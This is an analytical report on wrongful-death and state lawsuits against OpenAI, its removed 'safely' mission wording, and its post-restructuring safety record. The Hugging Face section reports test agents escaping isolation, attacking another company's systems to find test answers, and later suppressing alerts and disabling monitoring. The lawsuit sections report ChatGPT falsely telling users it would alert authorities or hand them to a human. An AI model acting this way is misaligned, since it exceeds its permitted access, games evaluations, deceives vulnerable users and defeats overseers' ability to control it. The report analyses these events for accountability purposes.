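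The Shamblin family also accuses OpenAI of deliberately aiding and encouraging suicide, one of several theories that the law firm McGuireWoods (2025) called novel. The plaintiffs' lawyers cited California's criminal statutes on aiding suicide and involuntary manslaughter when they asked for the cases to be handled together. This probably explains why Gioino listed both offences among the allegations against OpenAI. However, these are civil suits, so a verdict for the families would not be a criminal conviction.

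### OpenAI's response and the state of the cases

On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI published a blog post about improving how ChatGPT blocks content and directs people to emergency services. OpenAI wrote that its "top priority" was to avoid making "a hard moment worse", according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). OpenAI later disputed the allegations in court, according to *Can a Company Be Liable for Wrongful Death*, a law-firm article on the case.

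The same firm's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death and Product Liability Claims Over Teen’s ChatGPT Use* identifies whether ChatGPT counts as a "product" as a central issue in *Raine*. Strict liability developed for physical goods such as cars and power tools. If a court decided that ChatGPT was a service, the families would lose their strict-liability claims and would have to prove that OpenAI was careless. The mission statement has no bearing on whether ChatGPT is a product.

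On 14 November 2025, three days before Altman signed the tax return, the plaintiffs in the seven newer suits asked California's courts to coordinate their cases with *Raine*. Coordination puts similar cases before one judge, who can decide shared questions once. OpenAI supported the request. Matthew Raine opposed it, perhaps because his case was the oldest and he had the most to lose from a delay. First County Bank, the plaintiff in a later suit, also objected.

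Judge Stephen Murphy granted the request on 3 February 2026, in San Francisco Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). His order covered 12 cases: the original eight and four that had joined them. He left out a thirteenth, brought by Taylor Rose Knowlton, because he had no evidence that her lawyers had given proper notice. He paused all 12 until a coordination judge took over.

That order is the latest confirmed step in the coordinated cases. It's unclear whether the pause has ended, and no trial date, settlement or ruling on liability is confirmed as of 5 December 2026.

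Lawyers have kept filing suits, and by October 2026 OpenAI faced dozens. Kristie Carrier's wrongful-death suit, *Carrier v. OpenAI* (2026), makes the same seven claims as *Raine*, but some suits use different legal theories. In *Doe v. OpenAI* (2026), an anonymous woman's first claim is for negligent entrustment, which usually applies when someone gives a dangerous object to a person likely to misuse it. In *Lines v. OpenAI* (2026), Michael Lines added a claim for "negligent undertaking", the private claim in which OpenAI's public promises could matter most.

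### The suits brought by states

Florida was the first US state to sue OpenAI, and eight others followed on one day in October. California then sued over a different kind of harm.

| Plaintiff | Filed | Main claims | What it wants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Florida | 1 June 2026 | Unfair and deceptive practices, defective design, failure to warn, negligence, fraud, public nuisance | Damages, court orders, and up to $10,000 for each wilful violation |
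| Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia | 14 October 2026 | Breaches of state consumer protection laws | Financial penalties and court-ordered safeguards |
| California | 16 November 2026 | Unfair competition and public nuisance | Civil penalties and court orders |

*Office of the Attorney General v. OpenAI Global* (2026), brought by the Florida Attorney General's Office, is the broadest case. Its ten counts cover suicides, shootings, wrong medical and tax advice, and the collection of data from children under 13 without their parents' consent. The state is also suing Altman personally. Florida alleges that he overruled safety staff who wanted more time to test GPT-4o, and that OpenAI cut months of testing to one week to launch the model a day before a rival from Google.

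OpenAI's reply to Florida in court is unconfirmed. But less than two weeks after Florida sued, a spokesperson commenting on a subpoena from several states said that OpenAI works daily to bring AI's benefits to people "safely" and "in a responsible way" (Fortune, 2026). This wording closely resembles the deleted phrases "safely benefits humanity" and "responsibly deploy". OpenAI evidently still wants to describe itself this way in public, even though it removed those phrases from its tax form.

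The eight states each sued in their own courts. All except Arizona have Republican attorneys general, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), which draws on the technology newsletter Platformer. The states allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be agreeable to win users' trust, and that it then reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and helped people plan violence. Stan (2026), in *Arkansas sues OpenAI, alleging it misled users about ChatGPT safety*, reports that Arkansas wants $10,000 per violation and a pause in OpenAI's testing of advanced models.

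The states also accuse OpenAI of misleading people into thinking that it tests ChatGPT adequately while it undermines safety "in the pursuit of profit", according to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026). Florida's complaint contains almost the same accusation. Ebrahim makes the same charge, but the states have to prove in court that OpenAI misled consumers, which is harder than showing that its priorities changed.

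OpenAI answered that it has "industry-leading age-specific protections" and that "no system can be perfect". It also said it wanted to work with the states on industry-wide rules. It had introduced ChatGPT for Teens, with stricter limits and parental controls, in August 2026, and Fortune noted that the states' allegations may all concern events before then. A later improvement doesn't excuse earlier harm, but it could affect which safeguards a court orders. The child-safety group Common Sense Media reported in October that some of the new protections didn't work as intended.

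These cases could become expensive. In August, Meta agreed to an $18 billion settlement of claims by nearly every state over social media's effects on young people. The action against OpenAI involves far fewer states, so the settlement is only a rough guide to what OpenAI might have to pay.

California's suit is mainly about how OpenAI tests its models, rather than ChatGPT conversations. In *People of the State of California v. OpenAI Foundation*, Attorney General Bonta alleges that OpenAI assured the public it kept experimental models under strict control and constant oversight, then missed signs that they had escaped. OpenAI responded that it has improved safety since the summer, according to the headline summary of a Wall Street Journal article, *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public* (Wells, 2026). Bonta didn't need OpenAI's mission for this claim because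 he could rely on more specific assurances about testing.

### What the complaints say about the mission

Florida quotes two versions of OpenAI's mission. The first is from the 2015 founding announcement, in which OpenAI described itself as "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". Florida argues that this promise lasted only until March 2019, when OpenAI set up its for-profit arm. Florida doesn't mention that OpenAI kept repeating the phrase in its tax returns, including one Altman signed in November 2024. Those returns would have made its argument much stronger, since repeating a promise for years after breaking it looks worse than making one sincerely and later abandoning it.

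The second quotation is from a current page on OpenAI's website. There, OpenAI states the short mission, that AGI should benefit all of humanity, and says safety is "thus core to our mission" because safety means enabling AI's good effects by reducing the bad ones. Florida alleges that OpenAI falsely assured the public that ChatGPT was safe, partly by "representing a dedication to safety as a core part of OpenAI's mission". It makes a similar allegation in its fraud claim.

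Ebrahim complains that OpenAI took safety out of its mission, while Florida complains that OpenAI tells consumers safety is still in it. Both could be right about OpenAI's behaviour, but Florida's lawyers have little reason to emphasise the deletion, because OpenAI could then argue that it had stopped promising safety.

The page that Florida quotes is also relevant to the dispute about what the short mission means, because OpenAI treats safety there as implied by the words "benefits all of humanity". An attorney general could cite the page if the company's directors ever argued that the mission leaves safety out.

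The Raines use the mission to explain why they sued the nonprofit as well as the company that sells ChatGPT. In their amended complaint, they describe the nonprofit as the parent that "established the core safety mission it ultimately betrayed". A parent organisation isn't normally liable for its subsidiary's products just because it controls the subsidiary, so plaintiffs need to show what the parent itself did. The Raines point to the nonprofit's role in setting the safety mission and publishing the Model Spec, OpenAI's rules for how its models should behave. Florida uses nearly the same description to argue that its courts have authority over the nonprofit.

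This use of the mission could matter financially, since the Foundation held about $167 billion in OpenAI equity and share rights at the end of 2025. But it depends on the nonprofit's role in overseeing safety, not on the mission's exact wording. Deleting "safely" wouldn't help the Foundation much, because its own board committee can halt a release.

Florida's complaint never mentions Form 990 or the deletion, even though the state sued more than three months after Ebrahim's article and cited sources as varied as a New Yorker investigation and a papal encyclical. As of 5 December 2026, no complaint is known to cite the deletion, but the full wording of several later complaints, including those of the eight states, is unconfirmed.

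### Where a mission statement could count as evidence

Florida's complaint sets out tests for the main kinds of claim, and California's law is broadly similar. The table shows what each test requires and how a mission statement might affect it.

| Claim | What a plaintiff must show | Possible use of the mission |
|---|---|---|
| Defective design | ChatGPT was less safe than ordinary consumers would expect, or its risks outweighed its benefits | Almost none, unless OpenAI's safety claims shaped what consumers expected |
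| Failure to warn | OpenAI knew or should have known about a danger and didn't warn people adequately | Very little, because a general aim doesn't show knowledge of a particular danger |
| Negligence | OpenAI failed to take reasonable care and caused foreseeable harm | Weak evidence that OpenAI recognised a need for care |
| Deceptive practice | A statement or omission was likely to mislead a reasonable consumer, to the consumer's detriment | It could be the misleading statement |
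| Fraud | OpenAI made a false statement, knew it was false, and people relied on it to their cost | It could be the false statement, if people relied on it |

The mission is least useful in the design claims. A model that encourages self-harm is equally dangerous whether or not its maker promises safety. The plaintiffs will need evidence about the product, such as test results, conversation records and safer designs that OpenAI could have used. The warning claims also need evidence of this kind. Florida cites OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4, in which the company acknowledged that the model could give advice on committing crimes. The report is much better evidence of what OpenAI knew than any version of its mission.

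In negligence cases, the law sets the standard of reasonable care, and OpenAI can't change that standard by adding "safely" to its mission or removing it. The families' right to a reasonably safe product therefore doesn't depend on the mission statement, which is the main reason the deletion matters so little to them.

A claim for negligent undertaking is different, because people who take on the job of protecting others can be liable if they do it carelessly. But a plaintiff generally has to identify a specific task, and "safely benefits humanity" is too general. Messages from ChatGPT would be more useful to a plaintiff. According to Florida, ChatGPT told Joshua Enneking that it would alert the authorities if he described a specific and imminent plan to end his life, and then didn't do so. Zane Shamblin's parents allege that ChatGPT displayed a message about handing him over to a human when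 no transfer took place. A user in distress might have relied on either message, but hardly anyone in that position would have relied on the mission statement in OpenAI's tax return.

The mission is most likely to matter in deception claims, but even there the tax form is poor evidence. Florida's law applies to "trade or commerce", which it defines as activities such as advertising and providing goods or services. A charity's IRS return doesn't fit that definition well, while a web page about safety fits better because potential customers may read it.

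OpenAI could also argue that a mission is an aspiration, not a factual claim about ChatGPT. Courts often treat vague, favourable statements by companies, known as puffery, as too general to mislead a reasonable person, and a court would struggle to decide whether safety is "core" to a company's purpose. Florida's other main quotation, that ChatGPT "helps keep teens safe by default", is easier to test because a court could compare it with how ChatGPT responds to teenagers.

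That defence would be slightly awkward for OpenAI. It would have to tell a court that consumers shouldn't take its statements about a safety mission literally, even though its directors have a legal duty to follow that mission when making safety decisions. The two positions are compatible, because directors can be required to pursue safety without guaranteeing that every product is safe. But critics would quote the argument to the attorneys general.

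The deletion might have some value as evidence of OpenAI's state of mind. Florida accuses OpenAI of consciously disregarding people's safety and has reserved the right to seek punitive damages, which punish a defendant for especially bad conduct. Florida's lawyers could present the edit as one more sign that OpenAI put profit first. OpenAI would answer that it had used the short mission since 2018 and that nobody knows why the form changed. Unless internal documents showed that someone wanted to drop safety, a judge might well decide that the edit would prejudice a jury more than inform it.

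The edit is even less useful in the older cases because it came after the events in them. Adam Raine used ChatGPT from September 2024 until his death in April 2025, and throughout that time OpenAI's latest return on file still had "safely" in its mission. OpenAI changed the form months later, so the change can't have contributed to his death. At most, his parents could argue that OpenAI failed to live up to the commitment to safety it professed at the time, which would rely on the old wording rather than its removal.

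Suppose two people suffer the same harm from the same version of ChatGPT, one in October 2025 and the other in January 2026. Both subscribed after seeing an advertisement that called it safe. OpenAI's published mission line included "safely" when the first person was harmed but not when the second was. Their claims about design, warnings, negligence and the advertisement would be identical. The first person would have an extra argument only if they had read the mission line in OpenAI's tax return and relied on it when they subscribed.

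The lawsuits are another possible motive for the deletion. With at least eight cases pending, OpenAI's lawyers might have wanted fewer statements about safety that plaintiffs could quote. This explanation fits the date of the return but not the rest of the evidence. A lawyer trying to reduce the company's exposure would have changed the website first, yet OpenAI was still telling the public in June 2026 that safety was "core" to its mission. It also left "safely benefits humanity" elsewhere on the same form.

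The suits could eventually help explain why OpenAI removed the word. Plaintiffs can demand internal documents relevant to their claims, and a judge might allow questions about the mission in a case that accuses OpenAI of lying about its commitment to safety. Florida has the strongest grounds for asking, because it has already made the mission part of its case.

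## What OpenAI did about safety after the restructuring

OpenAI's safety record since October 2025 is mixed. In July 2026 its experimental models broke into another company's computers, after staff had noticed warning signs and let testing continue. But OpenAI's safety committee has delayed models, and since the attack OpenAI has paused some training and agreed to let outside researchers work in its offices. Critics who think OpenAI demoted safety can find support in this record, but it's much harder to connect any of it to the deletion of "safely".

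### The attack on Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and data. In July 2026, some 700 AI agents, which are programs that use an AI model to carry out tasks with little human direction, attacked its systems for about two and a half days. OpenAI had been testing the hacking skills of unreleased models and had meant to keep them off the internet. Hugging Face concluded that the agents were looking for the answers to the test, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The agents got into five customer datasets, but Hugging Face found no effect on its other customer-facing models, datasets or applications.

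The problems had started two months earlier. The dates below come from Not For Private Gain's September 2026 review, which draws on press reports and OpenAI's disclosures.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | Agents that should have been isolated from each other start exchanging messages |
| 27 June | OpenAI staff link suspicious activity to a test, but advise that stopping it "was not required" |
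| 4 July | Agents crash an internal server, which OpenAI repairs |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes the tests |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes a technical report, and two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, publish their own |

The decisions of 27 June and 7 July, when staff knew that agents were misbehaving and carried on, are the best evidence that OpenAI put something ahead of safety. The public record doesn't show why they carried on. They may have wanted to avoid delaying a product or misjudged how dangerous the agents were. One employee admitted that "related incidents have been happening for a while", which suggests that people had got used to them.

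OpenAI also failed to watch the tests properly. It has software that reads a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but it acknowledged that this software "did not run on the evaluations in this incident". OpenAI took about a week to realise that its own models had carried out the attack, and by then Hugging Face had told the public and the police.

These events show a gap in the conditions the attorneys general negotiated. The mission-only rule in clause 8 of the California memorandum applies to the company's directors, but the advice to keep testing came from staff responding to an incident. If nobody told the directors, they had no decision to make, and OpenAI could have obeyed the clause while the agents prepared to attack. It is unknown whether the Safety and Security Committee had heard about the earlier failures. OpenAI has said the committee is overseeing the investigation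 into the attack.

### The investigations that followed

California Attorney General Bonta opened a formal investigation in September and served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of that month, according to his office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). On 14 October, the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, demanded documents about safety incidents from OpenAI and its rival Anthropic, according to the *OpenAI Report Card*.

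California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November. He alleges in the complaint that OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI had publicly disclosed 27 incidents, Xinhua reported. OpenAI and the attorney general may be counting different things, but the gap is large and OpenAI should explain it. Bonta also alleges that the agents got into foreign government databases holding health information, and that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with little more than blog posts and redacted messages.

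An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the suit seemed to "single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab had identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The company says that since July it has, among other steps, published the two reports, notified affected organisations and strengthened safeguards (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*).

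OpenAI is right that Anthropic's and Meta's models also got into other organisations' systems during tests. But Not For Private Gain calls OpenAI's incident "arguably the most serious" and gives convincing reasons. An outside vendor's configuration mistakes caused the other two companies' incidents. At OpenAI, many agents worked together, the problem spread into the training of a model, and staff had seen early signs.

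In early October, OpenAI also disclosed that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and switch off monitoring. Boone notes that a month later OpenAI published research finding that more capable models are harder to supervise. Bonta cited both disclosures in his complaint. OpenAI probably would not have published either if it wanted to hide its safety problems, though it was already under investigation by then.

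The fines may be small. Bonta is seeking $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. If a court counted 80 losses of control as one violation each by both the Foundation and the company, the total would be $400,000, a negligible sum for OpenAI. A different way of counting could produce a much higher total. Bonta has also asked for court orders and for any profits from the alleged violations, and those would matter more.

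Bonta's public position had changed greatly by the time he sued. In October 2025 he said that his concessions ensured "safety will be prioritized", in the California Attorney General's statement on the restructuring. In his newsletter of 22 November 2026, he wrote that OpenAI "put growth and speed ahead of safety", as quoted in The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). But he sued under general laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, which also apply to companies that never signed an agreement with him. A claim under clause 8 would have required him to prove what the directors knew and considered.

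### Safety teams and their leaders

The *OpenAI Report Card*, written by campaigners, says that OpenAI has dissolved four safety teams "since then", meaning since it dropped safety from its mission. The timing is wrong, because two of those teams closed in 2024, when the latest tax return OpenAI had filed still included "safely" in its mission statement.

| Team | What it did | Closed | "Safely" in the latest return on file? | What happened to the staff |
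|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superalignment | Research on controlling AI more capable than people | May 2024 | Yes | Moved to other teams or left |
| AGI Readiness | Advice on whether OpenAI and the world were prepared for AGI | October 2024 | Yes | Moved to other teams or left |
| Mission Alignment | Keeping OpenAI's work in line with its mission | February 2026 | No | Kept on similar work, according to OpenAI |
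| Preparedness | Assessing catastrophic risks from models | July 2026, disputed | No | OpenAI says the team still exists |

In February 2026, the same month that Ebrahim reported the removal of "safely", Platformer reported that OpenAI had closed its mission alignment team. OpenAI had set up the team in September 2024 under Joshua Achiam, a safety researcher, to check that its technology served the goal of AGI benefiting all of humanity. Achiam became "chief futurist", a job focused on AI's long-term effects on society. The Chinese business outlet Yicai, in *OpenAI首席未来学家宣布离职* (2026), calls the position nominal and reports that he lost the power to review products before launch. In July he announced that he was leaving after almost nine years. He gave no specific reason, but said that he could now pursue the same mission outside a top AI lab.

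The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, but the company disputes this, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*. The campaigners say OpenAI closed the team "right before" the Hugging Face attack, which also happened in July, but the order of the two events is uncertain.

OpenAI also lost its head of safety, Johannes Heidecke. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) describes a merger of the safety and research departments under a new vice president. *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* (Chen, 2026) reported on 11 July that Heidecke's replacement will run both teams. OpenAI did not yet know about the attack on Hugging Face, so his departure can't have been a response to it.

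A reasonable argument for this kind of reorganisation is that safety staff who work alongside the people building a model may notice problems earlier than a separate team would. But they also answer to managers who want to finish the model, and one executive now has to settle disagreements that two would once have argued out. The July attack is not an encouraging start, although most of the mistakes that led to it were made before the merger.

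### The two safety frameworks

OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026 but kept the older, stricter Preparedness Framework in effect. The table shows the main differences that Not For Private Gain identified.

| Subject | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Governance Framework |
|---|---|---|
| A model reaches a "critical" level of danger | OpenAI stops developing it further | No equivalent |
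| Outside testing | OpenAI works with third parties on tests | OpenAI "may solicit and obtain input" |
| Judging risks and safeguards | A named internal group, the Safety Advisory Group, is responsible | No equivalent |
| Models used only inside OpenAI | Covered | Largely not covered |
| Penalty for breaking it | None under SB 53, California's law on advanced AI | Up to $1 million per violation under SB 53 |

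The gap on internal models matters most. The models that attacked Hugging Face were unreleased, so the policy backed by legal penalties may not have applied to them. The stricter policy did cover models used internally, but OpenAI's staff still let the tests continue, so a better rule would not have been enough without someone to enforce it.

The older framework is also out of date. OpenAI promised to review it at least once a year, but by September 2026 it was 17 months old and didn't mention that OpenAI had split into a Foundation and a company. More seriously, OpenAI had put off writing the safeguards for "critical" models, planning to write them before any model became that dangerous. It still hadn't written them when it concluded that Astra, a model it was preparing to release, had critical hacking abilities. On 18 August it said it would update the framework, but as of 5 December 2026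 there was no confirmation that it had.

OpenAI's models appear to have improved faster than its safety planning. That is worrying, but it's different from deciding that safety matters less. A technique OpenAI reportedly used in Astra would be better evidence of such a decision. Not For Private Gain cites a press report that the technique makes the model smarter and cheaper to run but harder to monitor. If the report is true, OpenAI accepted less oversight for better performance soon after a failure of oversight led to an attack.

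### Delayed releases and paused training

Zico Kolter, who chairs the Safety and Security Committee, gave the best evidence for OpenAI's defenders when he testified in *Musk v. Altman* in May 2026. He said that "there were two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models", that the committee's requests for more data had led to delays on many other occasions, and that nobody had pushed back.

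His testimony shows that the committee does more than approve what the company proposes. But he gave few details, at least in the passages that Not For Private Gain quotes. The public doesn't know which models were involved, how long the delays lasted or what worried the committee. The committee dates from 2024, so both formal requests may have come before the restructuring. The lack of resistance could mean that executives respect the committee, or that it has never asked the company to give up much.

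The pause in August was larger. OpenAI stopped a "significant number" of training and testing jobs involving Astra until it could move them to more secure systems, but let jobs that already met the new standard continue. It restarted its largest training run on 28 August. Read strictly, the Preparedness Framework called for a complete stop, at least until OpenAI had written the missing safeguards. Even so, delaying its most advanced model while it was trying to raise money must have been costly, and it's the clearest case of OpenAI giving up speed for safety since the restructuring.

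Altman told the UN Security Council on 23 September that OpenAI had "unilaterally slowed down in the past" and would do so again (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down*). He argued that no level of catastrophic risk is acceptable, whether the estimate is 10% or 0.1%, and that companies shouldn't train a model without a strong case that it will stay under human control. By that standard, OpenAI should not have resumed its tests on 7 July. The company also asked California's governor to strengthen SB 53 with shutdown controls and independent audits, according to the *OpenAI Report Card*. If the state adopted those rules, they would bind OpenAI as well as its competitors.

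### Outside assessors

OpenAI was already using outside testers when it filed the shortened mission line. On 19 November 2025, two days after Altman signed the tax return, OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) called independent assessments critical to safety. In early 2026, OpenAI joined Anthropic, Google and Meta in a review of the risks from AI used inside the companies. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) thanks all four for giving more access and editorial independence than in earlier projects.

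The terms were stricter when METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, because OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the findings before publication. METR disclosed this at the top of its post, but readers still can't tell what it might have written without that requirement.

After the Hugging Face attack, Altman promised in September that independent evaluators would get "employee-like access" to OpenAI's systems, following a similar pledge by Anthropic. Ten days later, OpenAI published the areas it wanted assessors to cover and the principles it wanted them to follow, which included time to fix problems before publication, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce.

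According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six of its staff will spend four months at OpenAI studying whether models try to undermine the methods used to control them or their successors. Apollo secured the right to explain publicly what limits OpenAI placed on its work, which is an improvement on the approval process in June. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well OpenAI's own tests catch deception and manipulation.

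But the access is narrower than Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four groups seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal messages. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, which would discourage anyone who wanted to report a problem quietly. OpenAI answered that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

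The pilots also fall short of what GovAI, an AI policy research group, recommended in September. Its *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* called for continuous assessments with detailed reports at least every quarter, but both pilots are temporary, with Transluce's lasting six weeks and Apollo's four months. Mowshowitz's verdict in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) is fair. He is glad that OpenAI chose credible partners when nobody forced it to, and he thinks it has not kept Altman's promise. As of 5 December 2026, no findings from the pilots are confirmed, and Transluce's can't be complete because it announced its six-week pilot only on 13 November.

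### The Foundation's part in safety

Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, also testified in May. Asked whether the Foundation had staff working on AI safety research, he said that the company does the research and "ensures safety", while the Foundation does no research and is a "grantmaking organization". He was right that the Foundation isn't a research body, but he left out its most important job, overseeing the company's safety decisions through Kolter's committee. Not For Private Gain saw his answer as a sign that OpenAI's leaders think of the Foundation differently than the attorneys general do.

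The Foundation's spending fits Taylor's description. By September the Foundation had hired people to run its grant programmes but, as far as is publicly known, nobody to help supervise the company. The Foundation also had no chief executive. Paul Christiano joined the board that month and added to its knowledge of AI safety, but he is one part-time director out of 11.

The OpenAI Foundation's grants include safety work. In a March 2026 update, OpenAI said the Foundation expected to invest at least $1 billion over the following year in life sciences, the economic effects of AI, "AI resilience" and community programmes. OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba leads the resilience programme. The Foundation did not say how much of the $1 billion would go to resilience.

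Even $1 billion is small next to the Foundation's wealth. The campaigners compare it with the 5% of assets that a private foundation must distribute each year, about $10 billion on their valuation of roughly $200 billion. The comparison is a little harsh, because almost all of that wealth is stock in a company that isn't publicly traded. But Altman said in August that he expected OpenAI to have AGI internally by the end of the year, and if he believes that, the Foundation should spend its money quickly.

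Resilience grants are also weak evidence of how OpenAI treats safety in its own work. They could pay for better defences against cyberattacks across the economy without changing how the company tests its models.

### Compliance with the conditions

In September, Not For Private Gain assessed OpenAI's compliance with 20 conditions from the restructuring agreements. It rated OpenAI compliant on five and "presumed compliant" on eight, mostly because outsiders could not verify compliance. It found partial compliance on one and possible breaches of three, and left the other three undecided. The table gives its ratings on the conditions most closely related to safety, with developments up to 5 December 2026.

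| Condition | September rating | Since then |
|---|---|---|
| Safety decisions serve only the mission | Potentially noncompliant | California sued over the Hugging Face attack, and no court has ruled |
| The committee has a contractual approval right | Presumed compliant | Publication of the contract is unconfirmed |
| The committee can halt releases | Compliant | No further use of the power is confirmed |
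| OpenAI reduces risks to teenagers and others | Partially compliant | Eight more states sued in October |
| The company gives the Foundation staff and resources | Potentially noncompliant | Dedicated oversight staff are unconfirmed |
| A second director serves only the Foundation | To be determined | Christiano fills the place |
| Most company directors are independent | Potentially noncompliant | No relevant change is confirmed |
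| The company publishes a yearly report on its mission | To be determined | No report is confirmed |

OpenAI has done best on conditions that anyone can verify, such as appointing a director or keeping the Charter online. The possible breaches concern how people behave inside the company, where outsiders can see little. The ratings come from campaigners who opposed the restructuring but gave OpenAI credit where they found evidence for it. Their label "potentially noncompliant" is cautious, given that OpenAI's models had just attacked another business.

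OpenAI's first annual report on progress toward its mission would help most, because it is one of the few places where the public might learn when the committee delayed a model and whether it knew about the runaway agents before July. The report's publication is unconfirmed as of 5 December 2026, so nobody can say yet how it treats safety. If the first year ran from the day the restructuring closed, the report was due by 28 October and is more than five weeks late. OpenAI could reasonably argue that it needs to finish a year before reporting on it, which would excuse a short delay.

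### Whether the wording made a difference

No one can tell from OpenAI's conduct since October 2025 what effect removing "safely" had, because too much else changed at the same time. OpenAI took on shareholders with uncapped returns, prepared to list on the stock market and trained far more capable models. Any of these changes could have affected safety more than the wording of the mission statement on a tax form. The nonprofit's legal purpose, however, had stayed the same since 2020.

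OpenAI's conduct before the deletion doesn't suggest that "safely" had much effect either. The company closed its superalignment and AGI readiness teams while the word was still in the mission statement. If Florida's allegations are right, it also cut months of testing on GPT-4o to one week in that period. OpenAI closed two safety teams in 2024 and has closed at most two since the restructuring, so the closures don't indicate a sudden change.

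Other companies' missions also suggest that careful wording doesn't prevent accidents. Lévesque opens a November 2026 report on AI companies by quoting their promises to humanity. Google DeepMind's mission is to "build AI responsibly", and Anthropic's certificate of incorporation includes the word "responsibly". Anthropic's models still broke into other organisations' systems during tests, though the company might have had more such accidents without that wording.

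The August pause, Christiano's appointment and the embedded assessors all followed the Hugging Face attack, when regulators and the public were paying close attention. OpenAI would probably have done much the same with "safely" still in its mission, so the shorter mission doesn't deserve credit for the company's better behaviour either.

Research on ordinary companies also gives little reason to expect a single word in a mission statement to matter much. A 2011 review of two decades of studies, by Sebastian Desmidt and colleagues, found only a small positive link between mission statements and financial performance. *The Value of Corporate Culture* (2015), by the economists Luigi Guiso, Paola Sapienza and Luigi Zingales, compared the values that large US companies advertise with the companies' performance and found no apparent relationship. Companies did better when their employees thought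 top managers were trustworthy and ethical.

Neither study measured safety or looked at what happens when an organisation deletes a value it used to claim. Employees might learn something from a deletion that they never learned from the original word. But Guiso and his co-authors also found that publicly traded companies were less able to sustain integrity as a value. If that holds for OpenAI, its planned stock market listing is a bigger threat to safety than the new mission line.
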